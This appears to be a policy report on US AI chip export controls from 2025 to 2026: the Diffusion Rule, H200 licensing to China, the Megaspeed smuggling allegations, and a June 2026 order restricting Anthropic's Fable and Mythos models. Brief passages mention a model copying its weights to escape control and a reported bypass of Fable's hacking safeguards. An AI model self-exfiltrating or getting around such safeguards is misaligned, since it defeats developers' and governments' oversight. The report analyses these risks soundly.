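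The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated its reasons for the chip controls in the preamble to the Diffusion Rule, officially titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). In 2022 it had concluded that certain foreign military and intelligence services would use AI to speed up decisions, plan logistics and run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. China could also use the chips to design and test weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to monitor people on a huge scale without regard for human rights. BIS thought even a small number of chips could help with this.

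In October 2023 BIS revised the technical limits and extended the controls to more countries. It also began to require licenses for sales anywhere in the world to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in a third country.

By January 2025 the main control covered any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if its performance density was 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic circuits that use advanced transistors. A chip with a TPP of 3,200 and an area of 500 square millimeters has a density of 6.4, so the main control covers it. If the same chip had an area of 800 square millimeters, its density would be 4, and a lighter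 control would apply in fewer countries. The density limit covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers.

These measures describe hardware, and the harms BIS named were all things that a foreign government would do on purpose.

### Limits for most of the world

The Diffusion Rule addressed a new concern at BIS and other departments that, even in friendly countries, buyers with enough chips to train the most advanced models might pass the chips on, or thieves might steal the models. BIS published the rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it.

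The rule required a license to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's location and headquarters. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg counts 18 allies and partners in the most favored group.

| Group | Advanced chips | Weights of the most powerful closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No license if the buyer certifies how it will use them | No license |
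| Most other countries | Small orders without a license, then licenses up to a national limit, with more for approved data centers | Presumption of denial, except for secure sites of American and allied companies |
| China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

In most other countries, one buyer could import the equivalent of about 1,700 chips with a TPP of 16,000 each year without a license. BIS would normally approve further sales until the country had received the equivalent of about 49,000 such chips from 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse. It could double the national limit if the country's government promised to protect the chips.

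A company could get more chips by becoming a "national validated end user", a buyer that BIS had vetted in advance. It could then install about 40,000 chips in each approved country in early 2025, rising to 316,500 in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep such clusters about a year behind the size the most advanced models would need. BIS had also raised its supercomputer limits as technology advanced, but officials had based those limits on what was coming onto the market. For the new chip limits, BIS estimated how much hardware the dangerous use required and published the increases three years ahead.

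American and allied companies could apply for "universal" status, a single approval to build data centers almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. Companies with this status could put no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

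### The first control on closed model weights

The rule added closed model weights, meaning those a developer has not published, to the Commerce Control List. The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the figure that Biden's reporting order had also used. BIS explained how to count them. In a simple network, each item of training data takes about two operations per parameter to process and four more to adjust the weights. For a model with N parameters and D items of data, the total is:

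6 × N × D

By this formula, a model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion items of data. Later training, such as fine-tuning, also counted. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer also had to count the operations that produced the data and, if that model's weights were unpublished, the operations used to train it. Without this provision, a company could have used a large model to train a smaller one that stayed below the threshold.

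BIS was mainly concerned about theft. Anyone who has a model's weights can more easily remove its safeguards and can copy the weights anywhere. A terrorist group that obtained them might have the model's abilities permanently. For the same reason, BIS extended the control to models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

The control did not cover published weights. BIS knew of no published model above the threshold and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, because a thief would have no reason to steal them. The exemption is sensible as a measure against theft, but it made the control depend on what people could already get elsewhere, as the supercomputer limits had. If someone published a model that could help design a pathogen, weaker closed models would be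 exempt even if they were also dangerous.

### A data center in Poland

Suppose a Polish company wanted to run 90,000 chips, each with a TPP of 16,000, in Warsaw by the end of 2025. Poland belongs to NATO but was not among the 18 allies. The chips' combined TPP of 1.44 billion was nearly twice the limit for all of Poland through 2027, so ordinary licenses would not have been enough. As a national validated end user, the company could have installed about 79,000 chips by the third quarter of 2025 and almost 99,000 by the fourth, so it would have had to wait until October to install the last of its 90,000.

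In its application, the company would have listed its current and potential customers, any dealings with Chinese government or military bodies, and its plan for keeping certain Chinese equipment out of its supply chain. It would also have explained how it could prove the chips were still in Poland, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. Other departments would have reviewed the application with BIS, and American officials might have asked the Polish government for assurances.

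The building's computer systems had to meet the security standard the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud services, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server halls could not have windows. The company needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. It could not give unescorted access to people who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services. Most of these measures were due by January 15, 2026.

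Twice a year, the company would have sent BIS an inventory of its chips and a list of its customers. It would have needed BIS's permission to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold in Poland, but it could have rented out its chips for smaller training runs or for running models. It would also have had to prevent anyone from using the chips for weapons of mass destruction or human rights abuses. BIS did not ask for safety tests of the models that customers trained there.

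### Safety as a by-product

The security conditions for weights would have done the most to reduce catastrophic risk. They would have made it harder for terrorists to steal a model and remove its safeguards. They also required data centers to limit how much information could leave through any connection to the weights. Any connection fast enough to transfer all the weights out within six months had to be restricted to a narrow, carefully checked set of functions. For two trillion bytes of weights, that threshold is about 127,000 bytes a second.

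BIS wrote these limits to stop thieves, but they would also have slowed a model that tried to copy itself to another server. They would not have protected against a model that did harm through its permitted connections, for example by giving dangerous advice or attacking other computers. A developer that kept its weights in the United States did not have to meet them.

The licenses and regular reports would also have shown BIS where large clusters were and who owned them. BIS would have needed to know an American company's domestic total to check that the company kept half its computing power at home. Anyone trying to prevent a dangerous training run would want this information, but the reports counted chips and contained little about what the chips were computing. American companies that built only at home had no reason to apply for the status and would not have sent reports.

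BIS argued that slowing the spread of model weights and the largest clusters to the rest of the world would leave time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards. The extra time would have helped only if developers or governments used it for safety research, which the rule did not require. The restrictions on training would also have reduced the number of places where an accident with an advanced model could begin.

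Other provisions served only security, trade or diplomacy. Keeping Chinese investors and network equipment out of a data center does not make its owner more careful with dangerous models. BIS chose the 18 allies for their measures against diversion and for how their companies would use AI, so a reckless developer in an allied country would have faced fewer obstacles than a careful one in Poland. The requirement that American companies keep half their computing power in the United States could have concentrated training there, where BIS had the least power over it.

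### No safety conditions for American training

BIS did not mention loss of control in the rule's preamble. It came closest when it quoted a national security memorandum from Biden, which warned that harm "could occur even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked sufficient protections. The rule addressed that warning only through general security provisions.

Yet four months earlier, in its proposal for reports from developers, BIS had defined the covered models partly by their ability to evade human control. It took that definition from Biden's order, whereas the Export Control Reform Act directed it to focus on foreign threats. BIS's choice of advisers probably mattered too. It took its account of the risks largely from the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security, and developed the rule with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The AI Safety Institute,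 as CAISI was then called, would help determine which published model was the most powerful, and therefore which closed models were exempt. But it had no role in judging whether a model was safe enough to train.

The rule set no safety conditions for training inside the United States, mostly because domestic training is not legally an export. BIS did include a warning for American cloud companies that trained a model above the threshold for the US subsidiary of a company from outside the 18 allied countries. The cloud companies were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to send the weights abroad, but they were not expected to ask how the model behaved.

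BIS also gave up one of its few ways to influence American laboratories, attaching conditions to deemed-export licenses for foreign engineers. The Diffusion Rule waived its new license requirement for permanent employees of companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allies. Laboratories could more easily employ foreign engineers, but BIS could no longer use such a license to demand better containment.

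### Objections and rescission

The best argument for the rule was that Chinese companies were getting around controls on China alone. BIS cited public reports that they had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. It also pointed out that foreigners could still use even the most advanced American models over the internet.

The AI Diffusion Rule drew 67 public comments, according to a Federal Register record from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025). On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule would have become binding, the Trump administration announced it would rescind it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and undermined diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

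The diplomatic objection was strong. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 allies, so companies in Germany and Poland would have faced different limits within a single market. The burden on companies is harder to judge. BIS expected about 800 extra submissions, roughly 2 percent of the number of license applications it processed in fiscal 2023, but that excludes the cost of guards, assessors and dedicated machines for storing weights. As for innovation, the rule could have cost American companies sales, though BIS had argued that they also needed protection from theft to keep their lead. None of Commerce's three objections concerned catastrophic risk.

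Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told its staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). On the same day, BIS issued guidance on preventing the diversion of chips and a policy warning Americans about knowingly helping companies from China and other embargoed countries train AI models. The new guidance was narrower than the rule's worldwide system and returned attention to those countries.

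The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury said this left companies to decide for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the press release announcing the rescission was a rule. If it was, Commerce might have had to submit it to Congress for review.

The administration had planned to rescind only "portions" of the rule and replace it with a simpler framework for using American AI securely abroad. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

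The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also restricted renting computing power to Chinese companies. BIS again described harms that adversaries might cause, including better weapons, cyberattacks, stolen algorithms and disinformation. The rescission removed the Diffusion Rule's control on closed model weights and its security conditions for storing them abroad. BIS had justified both as protection against theft and misuse, so Commerce could drop them without discussing whether they might also have helped contain a model that escaped its developer's control.

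## Chip licensing and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In the 18 months between abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule and formally rescinding it, BIS continued to license chip exports and investigate smuggling under its older controls. This work centered on keeping advanced chips from China, the task best suited to the bureau's statute, staff and experience. Even so, its decisions often followed priorities set elsewhere in the government.

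### Money and measures of success

In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million of emergency money that Congress had given BIS. According to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*, this was 10.5 percent of the bureau's budget, which implies a total of about $190 million. Critics in Congress argued that the law required the administration to accept all of that year's emergency money or none of it.

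The Senate Appropriations Committee has since proposed $414.2 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, more than twice the 2025 figure, according to its bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The same bill would give the FBI about 28 times as much. The committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft in mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year it would fund. The summary describes the BIS money as protecting advanced technologies "from foreign adversaries", so a larger budget would not necessarily pay for work on accidents.

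The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described their record against chip smugglers as "extremely strong" in a joint statement on November 16, 2026. They cited 17 defendants charged under the Trump administration in six investigations involving chips worth billions of dollars, and an eighteen-fold increase in Commerce's export-control penalties compared with the Biden administration.

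In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, partly using a company registered as a real estate business. On December 8, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

Charges and fines show that investigators caught some smugglers, but not what share of the smuggled chips they stopped. The penalty figure covers every kind of export case, and one settlement as large as Applied Materials' $252 million could account for much of the increase. An estimate of how many chips had reached China would be better evidence of whether the controls worked, but the two departments did not make one.

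### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the limits on chip exports to China. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration halted its sale there anyway in April 2025, then assured Nvidia three months later that it could resume shipments. The chip had not changed, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that the reversal was part of negotiations with China over rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics.

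In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD, another American chip designer, would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales in China. On December 8, the day the Justice Department announced the Texas guilty pleas, Trump said Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 percent.

The government's share then became an import duty. Nvidia's advanced chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so those bound for China would not normally pass through the United States. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the H200s were routed through the country so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. BIS's January 2026 rule fitted this arrangement by relaxing the licensing policy only for chips shipped to China from the United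 States. The route also served a security purpose, because an American laboratory had to test a sample of the chips before they left.

On a $100 million order, the revenue share would have cost the seller $15 million after the sale. The duty would cost $25 million when the chips arrived in the United States, if customs officers valued them at the sale price.

### Fees and security purposes

The revenue share was hard to reconcile with ECRA's ban on license fees, because the companies were to pay for permission to export. The government could argue that the companies had agreed to share their sales revenue and had not been charged for processing an application. That argument is weaker against a second objection, that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

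The import duty formally avoids both bans because it is a tax on goods entering the country, but a company that wanted to sell H200s to China under the relaxed policy still had to pay it. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest grounds to challenge either arrangement in court, but they also wanted the licenses.

The payments are also hard to connect with ECRA's security purposes. A payment to the US Treasury does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese army, and if the chip would not add significantly to China's military potential, there is no military reason to require a license.

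The decision to allow the sales is easier to defend under ECRA, which treats the competitiveness of American companies as part of national security and has a foreign policy purpose broad enough to cover a concession in negotiations with Beijing. BIS also attached conditions to the sales, including limits on volume and checks on remote users. These are reasons to license some chips, but not reasons for the government to receive a share of the price.

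### Approvals and deliveries

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of records showing that companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu.

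The committee pointed out that the Pentagon had designated Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. That designation does not itself forbid chip exports, but it makes the approvals harder to explain if the agency was concerned only with security. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to sell through companies that might be fronts for smuggling.

US records mark the approvals of AI chips for China as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that exports of H200s to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

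China was also limiting the trade. In August, Beijing let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's American license was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A 25 percent duty on that amount would be $600 million. On November 17, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these sales and did not include any in its forecast. Nvidia stopped even though BIS had not withdrawn its approval. At the time, Nvidia's board was setting up a committee on national security and export controls.

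### The Megaspeed case

American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, of diverting some of the chips it bought from Nvidia to China.

The joint statement gives the official account of the investigation. Most claims that Commerce mishandled it come from unnamed officials. Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026) summarizes the claims that The New York Times published, and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) separates official statements from allegations.

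| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation | Joint statement |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspect the company and interview its chief executive | Joint statement |
| After the inspection | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Joint statement |
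| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel emails the BIS agents and says that Kessler has allowed the contact | Unnamed Commerce official |
| September 2025 | Singapore asks the United States for help and receives "limited information or assistance" | Singapore's government |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its work at the Justice Department's request | Unnamed sources |

Nobody has announced charges against Megaspeed, and no court has made findings about the company or Commerce's conduct. The two accounts differ mainly on whether Nvidia's intervention had anything to do with the transfer of the case.

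An innocent explanation is plausible, because the Justice Department prosecutes crimes and might not want a second agency questioning the same witnesses. A Commerce official told the Times that the agents declined to meet Nvidia's lawyer and that Kessler, after seeing the emails, told them to follow the rules strictly. But if Kessler had already allowed the lawyer to approach the agents, he had given a company connected with the case an unusual way to reach the people investigating it. According to Stanciuc, some officials thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case.

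In December the allegations spread beyond Megaspeed. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported that cases had "died inside Commerce". According to the report, as quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips nearly stopped in 2025, and frustrated Commerce investigators began taking cases to the FBI. Lutnick denied the allegations, according to International Business Times' *Commerce Investigators Sent Nvidia Cases to FBI After Being Thwarted Within Department* (2026).

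The charges against 17 defendants do not show whether Commerce's leaders obstructed other cases. A department can bring six good cases while obstructing others, and if BIS investigators did take evidence to the FBI, some prosecutions could have succeeded despite Commerce's leaders. But an investigator whose case has stalled may see interference where a superior saw weak evidence. The case files would show whether interference or weak evidence stalled cases more often.

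Both parties in Congress are looking into the affair. On November 4, the Republican chairs of three House committees invited Huang to a closed briefing. Senior House Democrats asked Lutnick for records on Nvidia's contact with the investigators and set a deadline of December 1, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Lutnick is due to testify on December 17.

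### The November rule on remote access

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called BIS's November 2026 rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. BIS released it days after Huang stepped down. Johnson notes that Commerce used its ECRA authority to issue the rule without prior public notice or comment.

The rule's main test is where a data center's customers have their headquarters. Suppose a data center in Japan plans to buy 1,000 advanced chips, each with a TPP of 16,000, and rent them to the Singapore office of a company headquartered in Beijing. The chips' combined TPP exceeds the rule's threshold of 12 million, so an exporter that knows of the plan needs a license. If the customer is instead a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent, the exporter does not need a license under this test, even if the customer will train the same model.

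Several provisions make the test harder to evade. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers count as one if digital links let them work as a unified whole. The license requirement also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived, even if it mixes American chips with foreign equipment. Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS will decide applications case by case.

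The rule's chip limit is a serious obstacle to training the largest models, which is what the rule is designed to prevent. At full speed, 750 chips of this kind, exactly the limit, would need more than two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the main reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. But the same chips could perform 10²³ operations, the order's threshold for biological models, in less than 19 hours, or in a little over two days at a third of full speed. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power to train such a model without anyone needing a license under this test.

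BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considered diversion likely. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS says countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions as well as tighter export controls.

The remote-access requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts people see in online shops and on social media. BIS said these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". Companies that use the exemption must meet conditions on reporting and customer checks, according to EconoTimes.

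The exemption also makes sense for preventing catastrophes, because a system that recommends products is unlikely to cause mass death. It shows that BIS can write a rule that depends on what a computer is doing as well as who is paying for it. Enforcing the exemption will be harder than writing it, because the chips that run a recommender system can also train a language model. Inspectors had the same difficulty with supercomputers in the 1990s.

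### Who directs the bureau

On November 13, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "Commerce has the pen". Public Trust Tracker links the remark to a report that the Treasury had pushed to blacklist Megaspeed. On November 15, BIS released the remote-access rule and attributed its text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

White House staff often shape regulations, and an administration needs some way to reconcile its departments' aims. The Treasury's role in writing a BIS rule is more surprising. The Treasury runs financial sanctions and takes part in economic diplomacy, but it is not one of the three departments that review chip license applications. Its role suggests that the formal licensing procedure does not reliably show who makes chip policy.

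The wording could mean that BIS's leaders opposed the rule, or that the White House wanted to show that officials outside a department under investigation had written it. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reported that the affair had exposed divisions within the administration, which fits either reading.

The president can go further than either department. On November 20, the day after the rule took effect, Trump said at the White House that "we're not allowing data centers to go into other countries". He said China would take them, threatened "tremendous penalties" for companies that built them, and said he had not briefed his officials. The rule contains no such ban and exempts American companies from the new license requirement for the five countries.

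A White House worried about accidents could add safety conditions to BIS's export rules in the same way, and could drop them just as quickly during trade talks.

### Resources, trade and mission

A shortage of money and staff explains part of this record. The bureau has about $190 million a year to cover every kind of controlled export, so it will miss many smuggled chips, and the White House made the shortage worse by withholding funds. Some senators also see problems in how the bureau is run. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a proposal to reform its licensing, partly by creating technical advisory committees.

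But a lack of resources cannot explain why the administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them in July. If senior officials obstructed investigations that agents were already conducting, a lack of resources would not explain that either. In Singapore, BIS had enough staff to inspect Megaspeed and question its chief executive.

Trade and diplomacy explain the licensing decisions better than security concerns do. Lutnick connected the H20 reversal to rare earths, and the government took a share of the revenue from the sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. If that is accurate, BIS's leaders were pushing for quick approvals when a security agency would be expected to look closely at each buyer.

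This explanation works less well for November 2026, because the remote-access rule made it harder for American companies to sell chips abroad and Beijing condemned it as "economic coercion". Scandal and pressure from Congress are more likely reasons for the rule. On November 12, four days before BIS filed it for public inspection, a group of senators urged Commerce to deal with remote access and smuggling.

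BIS's security mission gives it a reason to pursue smugglers aggressively, and doing so also produces arrests and fines that the bureau can count. If the CBS account is right, BIS's leaders impeded this work anyway. As with the Coast Guard's drug patrols, what superiors wanted seems to have mattered more than what was easy to measure.

The investigators' reported behavior is better evidence that the mission was real. Agents who take their cases to the FBI share credit with another agency and risk angering their superiors, so they would have little reason to do it unless they cared about stopping the chips. This fits Wilson's view that front-line staff and executives can understand an agency's mission differently.

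BIS's mission may also explain why its conditions for H200 sales did not cover how Chinese buyers tested their models for dangerous abilities, although ECRA's foreign policy purpose was arguably broad enough to allow such a condition. A bureau focused on adversaries might never have thought to ask about testing. But the White House had already decided that the sales should go ahead, and nobody above BIS appears to have wanted it to ask.

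## The June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, that it needed a license before letting any foreigner use its two newest models. Anthropic shut both down for everyone, including Americans. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) described the measure as the first export control on specific AI models. Commerce lifted the license requirement 18 days later, but by then other developers had seen that export law could take a product off the American market.

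### The voluntary order of June 2

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model counted, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received the model, and help choose those partners.

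The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing is narrow. It provides only that nothing in "this section" authorizes a license, preclearance or permit requirement for new models, and a later section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Commerce already had authority under ECRA, so its letter did not breach the order. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the letter the preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed, which is a fairer criticism of the policy than of its legality.

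### Four days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, American and British government testers spent weeks before the launch looking for ways around Fable's safeguards.

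Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House on June 11 that users could get around them. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering a request for feedback, according to a person familiar with the discussions. Senior officials, including the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff, met the next morning. One official said the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that the government felt it had "proof". In three calls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the problem was narrow, and officials urged the company to withdraw the model voluntarily.

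Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a license to export the models to any destination or to give any "foreign person" access to them, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

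A foreign person is a company organized abroad or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking users by location would have missed, for example, a Canadian engineer working in Chicago. To be sure of complying that evening, Anthropic had to suspend the models for everyone. The license requirement also applied to its own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

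### Using a model as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, as BIS had with Nvidia in 2022. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: ECRA's section 4817, on emerging technologies, and a BIS regulation for cases where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

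A user's question counts as an export only if the model is controlled technology and answering the question releases that technology to the user. Both conditions are doubtful, but if they hold, the deemed-export rule treats a release to a Canadian in Chicago as an export to Canada.

The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter never identified that item. BIS had previously tried to control model weights, but not a model itself.

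It is even less clear whether using a model releases it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user receives an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and its opinions on cloud computing suggested the same. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power.

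Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that computers run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet BIS does not count giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. The comparison works well for someone who asks a few questions, but less well for a laboratory that sends millions.

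Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework "facially plausible" and offers another theory: an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might itself be controlled technology, and the user certainly receives the answer. But this theory mainly supports blocking dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers.

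The Harvard essay also says BIS could not easily have added the models to its control list, because it had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. However, the rule's control on closed model weights was still in the regulations in June, although BIS was not enforcing it. Enforcing that control would have given Commerce a published rule to cite but would not have covered ordinary users, who never receive the weights.

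The military-intelligence regulation was an odd basis for a worldwide ban, because it concerns particular countries and the letter covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but calls it unprecedented to require a license for every foreigner on those grounds.

### Doubts about process and review

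The lawyer Brian Egan wrote in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* that Commerce had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular buyers, but never so broadly. He also found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, and thought public guidance could end the speculation. He wrote that Commerce might have no alternative to one-off private orders unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules.

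On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) reproduces the letter. The members asked who had tested the models, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as section 4817 requires.

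According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The departments that review license applications do not have to approve "is informed" letters. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that this was CAISI's job, which meant that BIS depended on others to judge the danger of models it had the power to stop.

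The usual review would have been too slow for an emergency, but Commerce could have sent its letter at once and asked the other departments to review the decision within a week or two.

The courts have not settled the legal questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which made a ruling on that question less likely. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautioned against assuming that the government would have lost, since judges give it more leeway on national security. ECRA's exemption from most judicial review would also have helped Commerce.

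### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account, which Rozenshtein summarizes. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown it could bypass Fable's safeguards, that this made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known. It later added that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. At least eight, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

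If that is right, keeping Fable from Chinese intelligence officers would have denied them little, at least for these tasks. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and its comparison does not show what else a bypass might have made possible. The government has not published its own evidence. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this with the company.

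*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 security researchers objected to the ban because it was hampering defensive work. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own AI testers did not share the alarm that led to the shutdown.

### Terms for lifting the controls

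Lutnick first relaxed the order on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic could again supply Mythos to organizations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The order still applied to Fable, even though Mythos had fewer safeguards. This makes some sense, because officials could vet a short list of organizations but not the general public.

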